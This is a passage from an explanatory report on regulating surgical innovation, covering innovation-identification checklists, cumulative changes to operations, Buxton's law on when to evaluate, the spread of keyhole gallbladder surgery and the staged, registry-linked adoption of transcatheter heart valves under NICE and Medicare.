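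The checklist is broader than the definition. A surgeon's first attempt at a standard operation gets a "no" on the checklist, although the researchers' definition doesn't count it as an innovation. The researchers made the checklist broad so that a hospital could offer training or supervision whenever a surgeon did something unfamiliar.

*Macquarie Surgical Innovation Identification Tool (MSIIT)* (Blakely, Selwood and colleagues, 2016) sets out a plan to pilot the checklist at two Australian hospitals, one public and one private. The researchers would first interview and survey administrators and surgical teams about how to fit the checklist into their work. Staff would then complete it for every operation during a trial period, and the researchers would compare the rate of innovation found with the checklist to the rate in the hospitals' existing records. The Macquarie team presented a pilot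 study at a conference in Bristol in 2018, but no full report seems to have followed, so it is unclear how many operations the checklist flags or how many of those deserve a closer look.

### The case for dropping "innovation"

Birchley and colleagues in Bristol set out to write a better definition of surgical innovation. They gathered 220 sources from surgery, ethics, economics and other fields, and analysed 72 closely. The sources contradicted one another on basic points, such as whether innovation is a single event or a long process, and whether it depends on what the surgeon intends. One published definition covered only major, unvalidated departures from standard practice, while another included any procedure that might cost more.

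They also made four criticisms of the Macquarie checklist:

- It replaces "innovative" with "new", which is hardly clearer.
- Every operation contains familiar steps, so a surgeon who wants to avoid review can describe almost anything as a variation.
- It produces many false alarms and leaves the surgeon to sort them out.
- Surgeons have conflicts of interest and may be the wrong people to judge their own work. Asking the whole theatre team might help, but junior members may defer to the surgeon.

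The first criticism seems the weakest. Whether a surgeon has used a particular device before is a factual question, and a hospital can check the answer. The fourth is more serious. The College's guide describes a breast surgeon who devised a "cleavage-sparing mastectomy" on his own, outside peer review, and harmed large numbers of patients. A checklist does little to stop a surgeon who won't fill it in honestly. But however the form is worded, any trigger that relies on the surgeon to come forward has this problem.

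Birchley and colleagues concluded that regulators and researchers should stop using "innovation" as a category, though people could still use the word in conversation. They thought oversight should instead depend on how much people know in advance about an operation's safety and efficacy.

Ives, Birchley and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding behind 'innovation'*, developed this into a proposal to regulate by risk. They object to the word "innovation" partly because it sounds like praise. A patient who hears that an operation is innovative may assume it is better, when the surgeon knows only that it is different.

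Under the staged approach, newness is a matter of degree and depends on who does the operation and where. Any change to a surgeon's practice is somewhat new, and the more uncertainty it brings, the newer it is. An operation is completely new if too few results have been reported to assess it, and partly new if that is true of at least one component. The next step is to assess the risk. A completely new, high-risk operation might need registration, formal approval and a proper evaluation, much like research. For a partly new, low-risk one, registering it and reporting the results might be enough.

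This is an improvement because it replaces an argument about a label with a question about evidence, and it doesn't force a single yes or no on very different cases. But Ives and colleagues leave the regulatory system for later work. They don't say who would assess the risk, or how small a change must be for a surgeon to skip the assessment. Surgeons would soon treat the assessment as a formality if they needed one every time they moved an instrument opening, but if they could decide which changes were too small to assess, they would again be judging their own changes.

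*Transparent oversight is key to safe surgical innovation* (Moura, 2025) summarises an article in the College's own *Bulletin* that recommended a structured risk assessment for any change in surgical practice.

### A bowel operation moves to a robot

Suppose a surgeon has removed bowel tumours by keyhole surgery for years and now wants to do the same operation with a robot, which holds the instruments while the surgeon controls them from a console. Whether this counts as a new operation depends on which test is used and who has already done it with a robot.

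| Test | First robotic bowel operation anywhere | First at this hospital today | A second surgeon's first at the same hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the world | Yes | No | No |
| New to the hospital | Yes | Yes | No |
| New to the surgeon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May differ in safety or efficacy (NICE) | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |
| Macquarie definition | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Macquarie checklist | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
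| Risk assessment (Ives and colleagues) | Very new: approval and evaluation | Somewhat new: at least register and report | Less new: probably register and report |

All the tests give the same answer for the first robotic bowel operation ever performed. Their answers differ once other hospitals have published results, which is the situation most committees face.

Under NICE's test, the answer is the same for the last two surgeons because the test concerns the procedure, not who performs it. The answer is only "arguable" because it depends on how people compare robotic surgery with keyhole surgery. Someone who sees the robot as a better way to hold keyhole instruments will expect similar results, but someone thinking about how to set up an unfamiliar machine, or what the team should do if it fails, may not.

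The Macquarie definition is also ambiguous about when a device stops being innovative. Its examples of innovative devices include a "surgical robot", without qualification. But by its three criteria, a robot that surgeons elsewhere have used for years on the same organ and the same kinds of patient should no longer count.

The hospital committees that Blazeby and colleagues followed used NICE's guidance for keyhole surgery to approve robotic operations on the bowel and for two groups of gynaecological conditions. The study classed these operations as modifications, and none went to NICE. The local trigger did work, in that the proposals reached a committee. In 2025 NICE supported the use of five robotic systems only while more evidence is gathered, which suggests it saw more uncertainty than the committees had.

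### Small changes that add up

A surgeon might change the stapler one year and move an instrument opening the next. Later she starts joining the bowel inside the abdomen instead of outside it, and then accepts patients who have had abdominal surgery before. Each time, she compares the new version with the previous one and reasonably calls the difference minor. After several years, nobody has tested the operation she now performs as a whole. There may be good evidence for each part, but the parts can affect one another.

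Some arithmetic shows why nobody might notice. Suppose 5% of patients have a serious complication after the original operation, and the surgeon makes ten changes, each of which multiplies the rate by 1.1. The first change raises it from 5% to 5.5%. After all ten, it is

5% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 13%

A trial of the first change would need about 31,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial comparing the original operation with the final version would need only about 200 in each group. Many real changes will help, but a review that always compares an operation with its previous version can miss a large change in risk.

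Devices can change gradually in the same way. In the United States, a device can be cleared because it is similar to an older one, called the predicate, and can then serve as the predicate for the next device. In *Development of a conceptual framework for reporting modifications in surgical innovation*, Hossaini, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) found the terms "predicate creep" and "design drift" used for a series of minor improvements that ends in an entirely different product. Frequent small updates to an AI model raise a similar question about when the model counts as new. Hossaini and colleagues reviewed 49 articles that discussed modifications to operations or devices, and none defined a modification. Several called changes "major" or "minor". A major change to an operation usually meant one that brought more risk or uncertainty, required more training, or needed outside scrutiny.

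To detect drift, someone has to write the changes down. Olivier and colleagues examined how well researchers do this in their 2025 review of 104 IDEAL studies. Seventy-six of the studies (73%) reported at least one modification, and together they described 425:

| What changed | Modifications |
|---|---|
| The procedure | 283 (67%) |
| The device | 94 (22%) |
| Which patients could have it | 48 (11%) |

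In 56 of the 425 changes, surgeons switched to another operation or gave up, so the total overstates how often they redesigned a procedure. Only two studies said whether a change was major or minor, and six said whether it was planned. Fewer than half of the studies (44) discussed the benefits or drawbacks. Some reported only that the technique needed refinement, which is too vague to be useful.

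Under IDEAL, surgeons are expected to still be changing the technique in stage 2a, and about seven in ten of the studies at that stage reported modifications. In stage 2b, when more hospitals take up the operation, only four of 12 did. The technique may have settled by then, or surgeons may have stopped recording their changes. A reader can't tell which, because a study that doesn't mention modifications may still have had some. These studies all named IDEAL in the title or abstract, so other surgical research probably records changes less well.

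In *Concise stakeholder-informed tool for reporting modifications to innovative surgical procedures and devices*, Olivier, Macefield and colleagues (2026) present a one-page checklist for recording how a new operation changes. They refined it through interviews with 20 people, including surgeons and methodologists. Researchers describe the original operation, then list each change, the patients it affected, the reason for it and what followed. If nothing changed, they must say so. Nobody has yet tested the checklist in a study where surgeons were still changing the operation.

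With such a log, a hospital committee could also compare an operation with the last version that anyone evaluated, and review it again after a set number of changes or years. Birchley and colleagues mention another suggestion: leave a single departure alone but require oversight once the surgeon repeats it. The committee would then not have to review every one-off improvisation, but it would still consider each repeated change separately.

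### What would show that one trigger works better

A trigger can fail by missing a change that harms patients or by sending harmless changes to review. Suppose a hospital performs 10,000 operations a year, and 20 of them involve a change that seriously raises the risk. A broad trigger flags 500 operations, including 18 of the 20. A narrow one flags 50, including 12. The broad trigger catches six additional dangerous changes but requires 450 more reviews, or 75 for each additional dangerous change. That may be worthwhile if a review takes ten minutes, but not if it requires a committee meeting.

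No study seems to have measured these quantities. The Macquarie pilot was designed to compare rates of innovation, but a higher rate could mean either better detection or more false alarms. AHRQ PSNet (2019), a patient-safety website, summarises a before-and-after study at one cancer centre, which found that a dedicated review team assessed new products faster than the previous process. Faster review makes a broad trigger more practical, but it doesn't show whether the team reviewed the right proposals.

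A better study would record every planned departure from usual technique at several hospitals, have independent assessors apply all the triggers to the same cases, and follow the patients. It would need many thousands of operations, because dangerous changes are rare. Researchers could get a quicker but weaker answer by describing past operations to assessors, using only what was known at the time, without revealing which later proved harmful. Hospitals could also adopt a new trigger in a random order, which would show whether patients did better and whether surgeons started to avoid the committee.

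Consistency would be the easiest thing to test first. Researchers could send the same 50 proposals to a dozen hospital committees and see how often they agreed on which ones needed review. If hospitals apply the same trigger differently, surgeons can't know in advance whether a changed operation needs review.

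## When to evaluate: Buxton's law and keyhole gallbladder surgery

Surgeons who agree that an operation is new can still disagree about when to test it. Martin Buxton, a British health economist, observed in 1987 that it is "always too early" to evaluate until "suddenly, unfortunately, it's too late". Researchers now call this Buxton's law. Blencowe and Blazeby (2016), in *Beyond Buxton*, think it is particularly true of surgery.

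Buxton's remark came out of helping to evaluate Britain's early heart transplant programmes. His paper on measuring their benefits appears in a collection edited by Teeling Smith (1983), *Measuring the Social Benefits of Medicine*, and he returned to the subject in a chapter for Johnston and Sussex (2000), *Surgical Research and Development in the NHS*. Early results reflected the learning curve of the whole team as well as the surgeon's. But if the health service had refused to pay until transplants were good value, nobody could have gained the experience that might make them so. Buxton accepted that someone had to fund the learning, but not indefinitely, because at some point surgeons who say they are still learning are just doing the operation.

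### Why the right moment is so short

There is always a reason to wait. John Wallwork, a heart surgeon who contributed to the same book, gives the example of stents, the small tubes that hold coronary arteries open. Doctors could always say that next year's stents would be better. Rival treatments improve too, so a trial may end up comparing two techniques that surgeons have already replaced. (AI developers replace their models faster still.)

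By the time a technique has settled, surgeons and patients may already have made their choice. Buxton describes how awkward it is to ask surgeons to assign patients at random to either an operation they have praised in long published case series or one they have called inferior. Patients may reasonably prefer an operation that lets them walk normally within a week to one that means three months off work, even if nobody knows which gives better long-term results.

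Corrigan and colleagues describe the period between these two limits, which is also when a randomised trial would start under IDEAL. The period can't begin until enough surgeons have taken up the operation, and it has to last long enough to recruit patients. Buxton's law is roughly the claim that this period is often too short to use, or doesn't exist.

Delays in funding use up some of the time available for evaluation. Wallwork's team tried for many years to set up a trial of a pump for failing hearts, but each pump cost about £40,000 and nobody would pay for them. The team did get money to test a laser treatment for angina, but the trial recruited patients slowly at a single centre, and several hospital trusts bought the laser before the trial had finished.

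### Ways round the problem

One remedy is to start recording cases early. *Specific barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials on medical devices* recommends starting a detailed registry alongside the trial to record long-term outcomes. A registry can also continue after surgeons have made up their minds and a trial is no longer possible. But surgeons still choose which patients have which operation. Mowatt, Bower and colleagues (1997), in *When and how to assess fast-changing technologies*, point out that most new treatments are at best moderately better than the old ones, and the bias from choosing patients may be just as large. A registry can therefore reveal an obvious harm, but it can't reliably show that one operation is slightly better than another.

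A tracker trial keeps randomising patients while the operation changes. Surgeons might begin by assigning patients to the standard operation or to version A of a new one. When they improve the technique, the next patients have either the standard operation or version B. If a rival technique appears, the researchers can add a third group. They record every change, and their analysis accounts for the version each patient had. Once the technique stops changing, the study continues as an ordinary trial.

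But every change leaves fewer patients for testing each version. With 300 patients in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complications from 20% to about 12%. If those patients are split equally between three versions, each comparison has 100 per group, and complications would have to fall to about 7% for the same chance of detection. Researchers could combine the versions, but they would have to assume that the changes made little difference. Funders would also have to commit money without knowing how long the study would last. *Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* suggests estimating the value of adding a new treatment before changing a trial to include it, which might help with the cost.

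Mowatt and colleagues recommend assessing a technology early and then repeatedly. They describe proposals from the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, to reassess it when the disease, professional knowledge or clinical practice changes, or when a new assessment contradicts the old one. This again requires deciding how much change is enough. If the first assessment is encouraging, surgeons may also no longer be undecided, and few may be willing to randomise patients for the second.

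Other proposals try to identify the right moment to evaluate a technique. Barbara Stocking, whose work Mowatt and colleagues review, suggested a quick study when a profession's opinion leaders are interested in a technique but not yet committed to it. Such a study may be too crude to justify a decision, and it depends on someone noticing the leaders' interest. Mowatt and colleagues looked for a signal in the number of publications but could not find a precise point to start evaluating.

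Publication counts can at least show that enthusiasm is ahead of the evidence. *Four eras of geriatric femoral neck fracture surgery* found a surge since 2023 in papers that mention a new implant for hip fractures, but no trial of the implant was among the most-cited papers. By then, surgeons were already adopting it quickly.

Blencowe and Blazeby describe how to tell when an operation is stable enough for a trial. Researchers break the operation down into steps and watch surgeons perform them. They repeat this until surgeons use much the same technique each time for the steps that affect outcomes. This gives researchers a sensible point at which to start a trial, though it doesn't stop other surgeons from adopting the operation in the meantime.

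Researchers can also start with a model. *Scenario drafting to anticipate future developments in technology assessment* proposes describing several ways a technology might develop and estimating the costs and effects of each. Researchers can do this before many patients have had the treatment, but the estimates depend heavily on guesses.

Early studies of new operations are still rare and often small, according to *Continuity of outcome assessment throughout the lifecycle of surgical research*. Some good trials do report before a procedure spreads widely. *From Approval to Evidence* gives the example of an implanted gastric stimulator for obesity, which surgeons dropped after a trial against a sham treatment. The trials of keyhole surgery for bowel cancer also reported before most surgeons had adopted it, but those of keyhole gallbladder surgery did not.

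### How keyhole gallbladder surgery spread

The gallbladder is a small pouch under the liver that stores bile, and surgeons often remove it when gallstones cause pain. Erich Mühe, a German surgeon, first did this by keyhole surgery in 1985, but few colleagues were interested. French surgeons took up the idea in 1987. Mowatt and colleagues date the keyhole operation's introduction to 1988 in the United States, 1989 in Britain, and 1990 in Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden. By 1992 it was the usual way to remove a gallbladder in the United States.

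The benefits were easy to see. Patients had small scars, less pain and a hospital stay of under two days. Newspapers reported this, and patients began to ask for the operation. Surgeons who could not offer it risked losing patients to those who could. Many surgeons learned it on courses of only a few days, practising on pigs before they operated on people.

The same instruments spread more slowly in other operations. *The Evolution of Laparoscopic Surgery in Routine Health Care* (1995) found much less use of keyhole surgery outside gallbladder removal. Surgeons considered how well the keyhole operations worked compared with open surgery, whether other less invasive treatments existed, and how difficult and expensive it would be to change.

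### Injuries to the bile duct

To remove the gallbladder, a surgeon has to cut the short duct that connects it to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the bowel. In keyhole surgery, the surgeon sees the ducts on a screen but can't feel them, and may cut the main duct by mistake. The patient may then need major surgery to rebuild it. Mowatt and colleagues report that surgeons commonly failed to notice the injury during the operation. Patients went home sooner than after open surgery, so doctors probably diagnosed the injury later, after it had done more harm.

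Open surgery injures a bile duct in an estimated 0.1% to 0.2% of patients. In 1991 the Southern Surgeons Club, a group of American surgeons, published the results of 1,518 keyhole operations in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Seven patients (0.5%) had an injury to a main bile duct. The rate was 2.2% in the first 13 patients treated by each surgical group and 0.1% in later patients.

Seven injuries are too few for precise rates, but a larger study from the club found a similar pattern. In 1995 Moore and Bennett analysed 8,839 operations by 55 surgeons and estimated that the risk of injury fell from 1.7% in a surgeon's first operation to 0.17% in the fiftieth.

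Studies of whole populations are less likely to leave out surgeons with poor results. In Western Australia, Fletcher and colleagues reported in 1999 that keyhole surgery carried nearly twice the risk of serious injuries to the bile ducts, blood vessels and bowel that open surgery did. Flum and colleagues examined about 1.6 million keyhole and open gallbladder removals among Americans on Medicare between 1992 and 1999. They found bile duct injuries in 0.5% of the operations, and the injured patients were much more likely to die in the following years.

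Keyhole surgery also led more people to have their gallbladders removed, an effect that would have been hard to see in a trial. Steiner and colleagues reported in 1994 that the rate of gallbladder removal in Maryland had risen by 28% since the technique arrived. The risk of death per operation fell, but because more people had surgery, total deaths did not fall significantly. Some of the extra patients had probably put up with their gallstones until an easier operation became available.

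In 1992, after reports of deaths and serious injuries, New York State's health department issued guidelines calling for surgeons to do about 15 of the operations under supervision before doing them alone. This would have covered a surgeon's first 13 cases, where the Southern Surgeons Club had found most of the danger. But many surgeons had already done those cases without supervision.

### Trials that came late

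Some surgeons saw the need for a trial while there was still time to run one. In 1989, before keyhole gallbladder surgery had spread widely, Alfred Cuschieri, a British pioneer of keyhole surgery, called for randomised trials comparing it with the standard operation. In a 1992 survey, surgeons and research ethics committees still mostly supported a trial, although surgeons with more experience of the keyhole operation were less convinced.

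A German group's experience is a clear example of Buxton's law. The group considered a large trial but postponed it so that surgeons could first learn to operate safely. After the first 100 patients, people argued that the benefits were so obvious that randomising would be unethical, and the trial never took place.

Smaller trials did compare keyhole with ordinary open surgery. Mowatt and colleagues list ten, published between 1992 and 1994, with 20 to 101 patients each and 553 in total. Keyhole patients had less pain and went home sooner, but the trials were far too small to measure the rate of bile duct injuries. A trial would need about 6,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that rate from 0.2% to 0.5%.

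Other trials compared keyhole surgery with open surgery through a much smaller cut than usual. Barkun, Kunz, McMahon, McGinn and Majeed each led one that Mowatt and colleagues describe:

| Trial | Recruitment began | Patients | Keyhole compared with small-incision surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkun, 1992 | September 1990 | 70 | Shorter stay and convalescence, fewer complications |
| Kunz, 1992 | October 1990 | 77 | Less pain, shorter stay |
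| McMahon, 1994 | August 1991 | 299 | Faster return to work, but by three months the only difference was that patients liked their scars better |
| McGinn, 1995 | June 1991 | 300 | Longer operation and more complications, but a quicker return to normal activities |
| Majeed, 1996 | January 1992 | 193 | Longer operation, with no significant advantage in hospital stay or recovery |

Majeed and colleagues took the most care to stop expectations from affecting recovery. All patients had identical dressings, so at first neither they nor the staff knew which operation they had had. Patients decided for themselves when to go home, and nobody told them how long to convalesce. The earlier trials may have partly measured what patients and doctors expected of keyhole surgery. Another explanation, from Mowatt and colleagues, is that seeing a small scar may itself help a patient recover, in which case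 the dressings hid a real benefit.

Later evidence, which came long after surgeons had chosen keyhole surgery, did not favour it over small-incision surgery either. In 2006 Keus and colleagues combined 13 trials for a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of the evidence. They found no difference in deaths, complications or recovery, and the small-incision operation was quicker.

Allori, Leitman and Heitman (2010), in *Delayed assessment and eager adoption of laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, counted about 3,000 studies of keyhole gallbladder surgery since 1985. They still thought researchers had ignored essential questions about its safety, outcomes and cost while it became standard. Much of the research was of the wrong kind, with 124 case series of more than 100 patients each published up to March 1995, but only 15 reports of randomised trials.

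### What staging would have changed

Keyhole surgery is still the standard way to remove a gallbladder. In a 2018 review of published results, Pucher and colleagues found bile duct injury rates of about 0.3% to 0.5%. Mangieri and colleagues found a rate of about 0.2% in American hospitals between 2012 and 2016. The 0.2% rate is close to the old estimates for open surgery, while 0.5% matches the Southern Surgeons Club's overall rate in 1991. Some of the difference probably comes from what researchers count as an injury and how long they follow patients. Some surgeons now use a robot for the operation, so the question of when to evaluate arises again.

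The surgeons who adopted keyhole surgery early were right that patients would recover faster than after open surgery. But many of the injuries were avoidable. Suppose 1,000 surgical groups each start doing the operation. At the early rate of 2.2% that the Southern Surgeons Club reported, their first 13,000 patients would have about 286 bile duct injuries, compared with 13 at the later rate of 0.1%. Supervision might well have prevented most of the 273 additional injuries, though not all, because a supervisor can't watch every movement.

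An earlier randomised trial would probably have done less than a registry to prevent these injuries, because few trials could have recruited the 12,000 or so patients needed to detect them reliably. A registry could have revealed the problem sooner. Among 3,000 patients, a rate of 0.5% would produce about 15 injuries, against six at 0.2%, and a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

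The surgeons' own figures were a clear warning in 1991. No one was responsible for acting on it nationally, and New York issued its guidelines the following year. Better evidence would not have been enough unless someone could limit who performed the operation.

British surgical colleges later proposed a scheme that could have done both. Only selected centres would use a new procedure while they tested it and worked out how to teach it. After that, only surgeons trained in the procedure could perform it. If the scheme had existed in 1989, far fewer patients would have been among a surgeon's first cases, and those who were would have had someone experienced in the room. Mowatt and colleagues think that controls on the spread of the operation might also have made a large randomised trial possible. If that trial had included a small-incision group, surgeons could have learned whether they needed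 the new equipment at all.

Delaying keyhole surgery would have meant a slower recovery for patients who had to wait for it or have the old operation. Suppose 100,000 patients a year would have had keyhole surgery, and each would have recovered two weeks sooner. A year's delay would add 200,000 weeks to their total recovery time. If it kept the injury rate at 0.2% instead of 0.5%, it would avoid 300 bile duct injuries that year, or one for about every 13 years of added recovery time. People could reasonably disagree about whether that is worth it. Patients might also have missed some of the fall in deaths per operation seen in Maryland, although part of that fall may have come from operating on healthier people.

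This calculation overstates how many injuries a year's delay would have prevented. Surgeons would still have had to learn the operation afterwards, and if they learned it unsupervised, many of the 300 injuries would have happened then. The calculation also overstates what patients would have lost by waiting, because surgeons could have offered small-incision surgery in the meantime, with much of the same benefit. The case for supervising each surgeon's first operations is therefore much stronger than the case for withholding keyhole surgery from everyone until a trial had finished.

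## Heart valves through a catheter: adoption under conditions

The aortic valve lets blood out of the heart to the rest of the body. In aortic stenosis the valve narrows, usually with age, and the heart has to pump harder to push blood through it. Money Talks News' *Medicare Just Reversed a 14-Year Rule That Made Heart Patients Wait* (2026) cites a large American study in which about 45% of patients with untreated severe disease died within four years.

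Surgeons conventionally open the breastbone and replace the valve while a machine does the work of the heart and lungs. Transcatheter aortic valve implantation (TAVI, or TAVR in the United States) avoids this. The doctor usually passes a folded valve up through an artery in the groin and opens it inside the old one, sometimes under local anaesthetic.

Keyhole gallbladder surgery had spread to almost all patients before the large trials could start. TAVI began with the patients who had least to lose, and doctors mostly waited for a trial in each healthier group before extending it to that group.

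### From the sickest patients to the healthiest

Alain Cribier, a French cardiologist, implanted the first valve by catheter in Rouen in April 2002. Surgeons had refused to operate on the patient, a 57-year-old man with heart failure. The valve worked, but the man died 17 weeks later of complications unrelated to his heart.

Such patients had no good alternative, so an unproven treatment was easier to justify. They were also the easiest group to test it in. In PARTNER 1B, American researchers randomly assigned 358 patients who were unsuitable for open surgery to either TAVI or medical care without a new valve. After a year, 31% of the TAVI group had died, compared with 51% of the others. TAVI prevented about one death in the first year for every five patients treated.

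Later trials compared TAVI with open surgery in patients who could have either. Most of these results come from NICE's *Transcatheter aortic valve implantation for aortic stenosis* (2017); the results of the last two trials came out after it.

| Risk from open surgery | Trial | Patients | Deaths: TAVI against comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high to operate | PARTNER 1B | 358 | 31% against 51% at one year (medical care) |
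| High | PARTNER 1A | 699 | 68% against 62% at five years (surgery) |
| High | CoreValve | 795 | 33% against 39% at three years (surgery) |
| Intermediate | PARTNER 2A | 2,032 | 17% against 18% at two years (surgery) |
| Low to intermediate | NOTION | 276 | 8% against 10% at two years (surgery) |
| Low | PARTNER 3 | 1,000 | 1.0% against 2.5% at one year (surgery) |
| Mostly low to intermediate, aged 70 or over | UK TAVI | 913 | 4.6% against 6.6% at one year (surgery) |

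Only the first difference in the table is too large to put down to chance. As the trials enrolled healthier patients, fewer of them died, and deaths became a poor way to tell the treatments apart. A trial needs about 90 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 51% to 31%, but about 2,070 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 6.6% to 4.6%.

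The two most recent trials dealt with this in different ways. PARTNER 3 counted deaths, strokes and returns to hospital together, and within a year 8.5% of TAVI patients had at least one, against 15.1% of surgery patients. Returns to hospital made up much of the total, and they matter less to most people than a stroke. The publicly funded UK TAVI trial, run at 34 British centres, tested only whether TAVI was not much worse than surgery. Its margin allowed up to five percentage points more deaths at one year, which is wide when so few patients die. The results ruled out an excess of more than 1.2 points. TAVI patients had fewer major bleeds (7% against 20%) but needed a pacemaker more often (14% against 7%).

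The catheter's route also matters. NICE's guidance describes a review of four trials in which patients treated through the groin were less likely to die within two years than surgical patients. Those treated through a small cut in the chest wall did no better than surgical patients and may have done worse.

Doctors are now extending TAVI to people who feel well. The EARLY TAVR trial randomised 901 patients with severe stenosis but no symptoms to immediate TAVI or regular check-ups. Over about four years, 27% of the TAVI group died, had a stroke or were unexpectedly hospitalised for a heart or circulation problem, compared with 45% of the check-up group. Death rates were similar (8.4% and 9.2%), and 87% of the check-up group eventually had a valve replacement. In November 2026 the valve's maker, Edwards Lifesciences, reported that TAVI had also produced better results than check-ups in patients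 with moderate stenosis, according to dpa-AFX's *Edwards' TAVR Cuts Risk Of Death Or Heart Failure Events* (2026).

### England: different rules for different patients

In 2008 NICE allowed TAVI only under special arrangements, which required hospitals to tell patients about the uncertainty and collect data. When NICE replaced this guidance in March 2012, Cardiovascular News reported that in 2008 there had been too little evidence to advise separately on patients who could have surgery and those who could not. The new guidance allowed TAVI under standard arrangements for patients unsuitable for surgery, kept special arrangements for those at high risk from surgery, and allowed TAVI only in research for everyone else.

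This was a fairly pure case of stage-gating. By 2012 NICE had the first PARTNER results for the two sicker groups and nothing comparable for the third. After the trials in healthier patients, it moved all patients to standard arrangements in 2017. It still says that only specialised centres should offer TAVI, that a team including a heart surgeon and a cardiologist should choose the patients, and that hospitals should enter every case in the UK TAVI registry.

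NICE can't enforce any of this, but the NHS's national commissioners could. They paid for TAVI only at selected heart centres and required those centres to submit their cases to a registry. Moat and colleagues reported the registry's early results in 2011. By the end of 2009, 25 centres had treated 870 patients, of whom 7% died within 30 days and 21% within a year. These figures were encouraging because the patients were mostly old and ill, although there was no comparison group.

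The 2017 recommendations still stand in 2026, and cost has become a separate limit. NICE's 2021 guideline on heart valve disease recommended surgery first for patients at low or intermediate risk, because TAVI was too expensive for the extra benefit. The NHS did about 7,700 TAVI procedures in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in 2022–23. The average valve cost the NHS £17,500 in November 2021, according to NICE (2024), and National Health Executive reports that NICE found no evidence to justify the price differences between valves.

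### The United States: no registry, no payment

The FDA first approved a TAVI valve in 2011, for patients who could not have surgery. The practice-of-medicine exemption left doctors free to use it in other patients, but Medicare could refuse to pay. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Most TAVI patients are old enough to qualify, so few hospitals could afford to ignore its rules.

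Medicare used an arrangement called coverage with evidence development, in which it pays for a treatment on condition that doctors collect specified data. The conditions of May 2012 are in CMS's *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Proposed Decision Memo*, a document from the agency that runs the programme:

- Two heart surgeons had to examine each patient separately and record whether open surgery was suitable.
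- A surgeon and a cardiologist had to carry out the procedure together, as part of a wider "heart team".
- A hospital starting a programme needed at least 50 aortic valve replacements in the previous year. Once established, its team had to do at least 20 TAVI procedures a year, or 40 over two years.
- The hospital had to enter consecutive patients in an audited national registry, which covered every maker's valves and recorded deaths, strokes, repeat procedures and quality of life.

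Medicare paid for uses the FDA had not approved only within a clinical study that met Medicare's standards. The researchers had to register the study before enrolling anyone and publish the results even if they were bad. They also had to tell patients about the higher risks of stroke and damage to blood vessels seen in earlier research. These conditions closed most of the gap left by the practice-of-medicine exemption without creating any new power over doctors.

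The registry's one obvious weakness was its short follow-up. Medicare wanted it to show how long the valves lasted, over five years or more, but hospitals had to follow patients for only one year. Researchers could use insurance claims to fill in some of the rest, such as whether a patient had a second valve, but not whether the first was wearing out in someone too frail to have it replaced.

Early results suggested that ordinary hospitals could do the procedure about as well as the trial centres. Mack and colleagues reported in 2013 on 7,710 patients at 224 hospitals, of whom 5.5% died before going home and 2% had a stroke. Holmes and colleagues followed 12,182 patients through Medicare claims and found that 24% had died within a year, about the same as in PARTNER 1A. By 2019, the share of patients who died within 30 days had fallen from about 7% to 2.5%. Better valves and more experienced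 teams probably account for part of the fall, but by then doctors were also treating much healthier people. Strokes have fallen less, and Walter (2026) reports in *Strokes after TAVR remain a problem* that registry researchers think the rate has plateaued.

Payment affected how fast TAVI spread in Europe too. Mylotte and colleagues found that its use in 2011 ranged from about 6 procedures per million people in Portugal to 89 in Germany. Use was much higher in countries with a specific payment for the procedure.

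### Volume rules and access

Under the 2012 rules, a hospital that did few open valve operations could not start a TAVI programme, however good its cardiologists were. This benefited established centres, intentionally or not. According to Citeline's *CMS Is Taking Another Look At Its TAVR Coverage Rules*, three California physicians asked Medicare to reconsider, arguing that the rules kept smaller hospitals from offering patients an alternative to open surgery. Medicare relaxed the volume requirements in 2019, broadly as the professional societies had suggested, JD Supra reports.

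Some evidence supports volume rules. Vemulapalli and colleagues (2019) compared hospitals in the American registry and found that 3.2% of patients died within 30 days at those with the fewest cases, against 2.7% at those with the most, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. That is about one extra death for every 190 patients. The data did not include hospitals too small to qualify, which might have done worse.

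Whether the rules were worth it depends on what happened to patients who lived far from a large centre. Those who travelled to one were probably slightly safer, but any who went untreated were harmed far more than the rules could have helped them, since in PARTNER 1B going without TAVI raised the risk of death within a year by 20 percentage points. Nathan and colleagues found that 98% of the American hospitals that started programmes between 2012 and 2018 were in metropolitan areas, and about half of those opened where another hospital already offered TAVI. Within large cities, they found lower rates of TAVI in areas with more poor, Black or Hispanic residents. Volume rules can't explain all of this, because hospitals also choose where to invest.

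### Younger patients and how long the valves last

The trials divided patients by how dangerous open surgery would be for them. This made sense for an 85-year-old, whose main concern is surviving the next few years. But a 60-year-old at low risk may live another 25 years and outlast the valve. The doctor may then be able to put a second valve inside the first. If not, a surgeon has to cut out the old one, which is riskier than a first operation.

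PARTNER 3 patients had an average age of 73, so the trial provides little evidence about people under 65. Sharma and colleagues found that by 2021 doctors were still using TAVI for almost half of Americans under 65 who needed only an aortic valve replacement. Medicare had less influence over this group because most people under 65 have other insurance.

The results on durability are reassuring so far. In PARTNER 3, about 3% to 4% of valves had failed after five years in both groups. Slightly more TAVI patients had died (10% against 8.2%, a difference that could be due to chance). NOTION followed patients for ten years and found severe deterioration less often in TAVI valves than in surgical ones. But the trial was small, its patients were about 79 years old on average, and more than 60% had died by then. Nobody can yet know how today's valves will perform after 20 years.

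### What Medicare changed in 2026

In June 2026 Medicare proposed to end the evidence development requirement for patients with symptoms and to cover patients without symptoms for the first time, on condition that doctors collect evidence about them. *Proposed TAVR NCD Released* (2026), from SCAI, a society of cardiologists who perform such procedures, reports that the proposal would also remove the minimum number of procedures required of hospitals and let one doctor do the procedure alone. The proposal did not explicitly require hospitals to take part in a registry, according to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Proposes Updates to TAVR National Coverage Determination* (2026).

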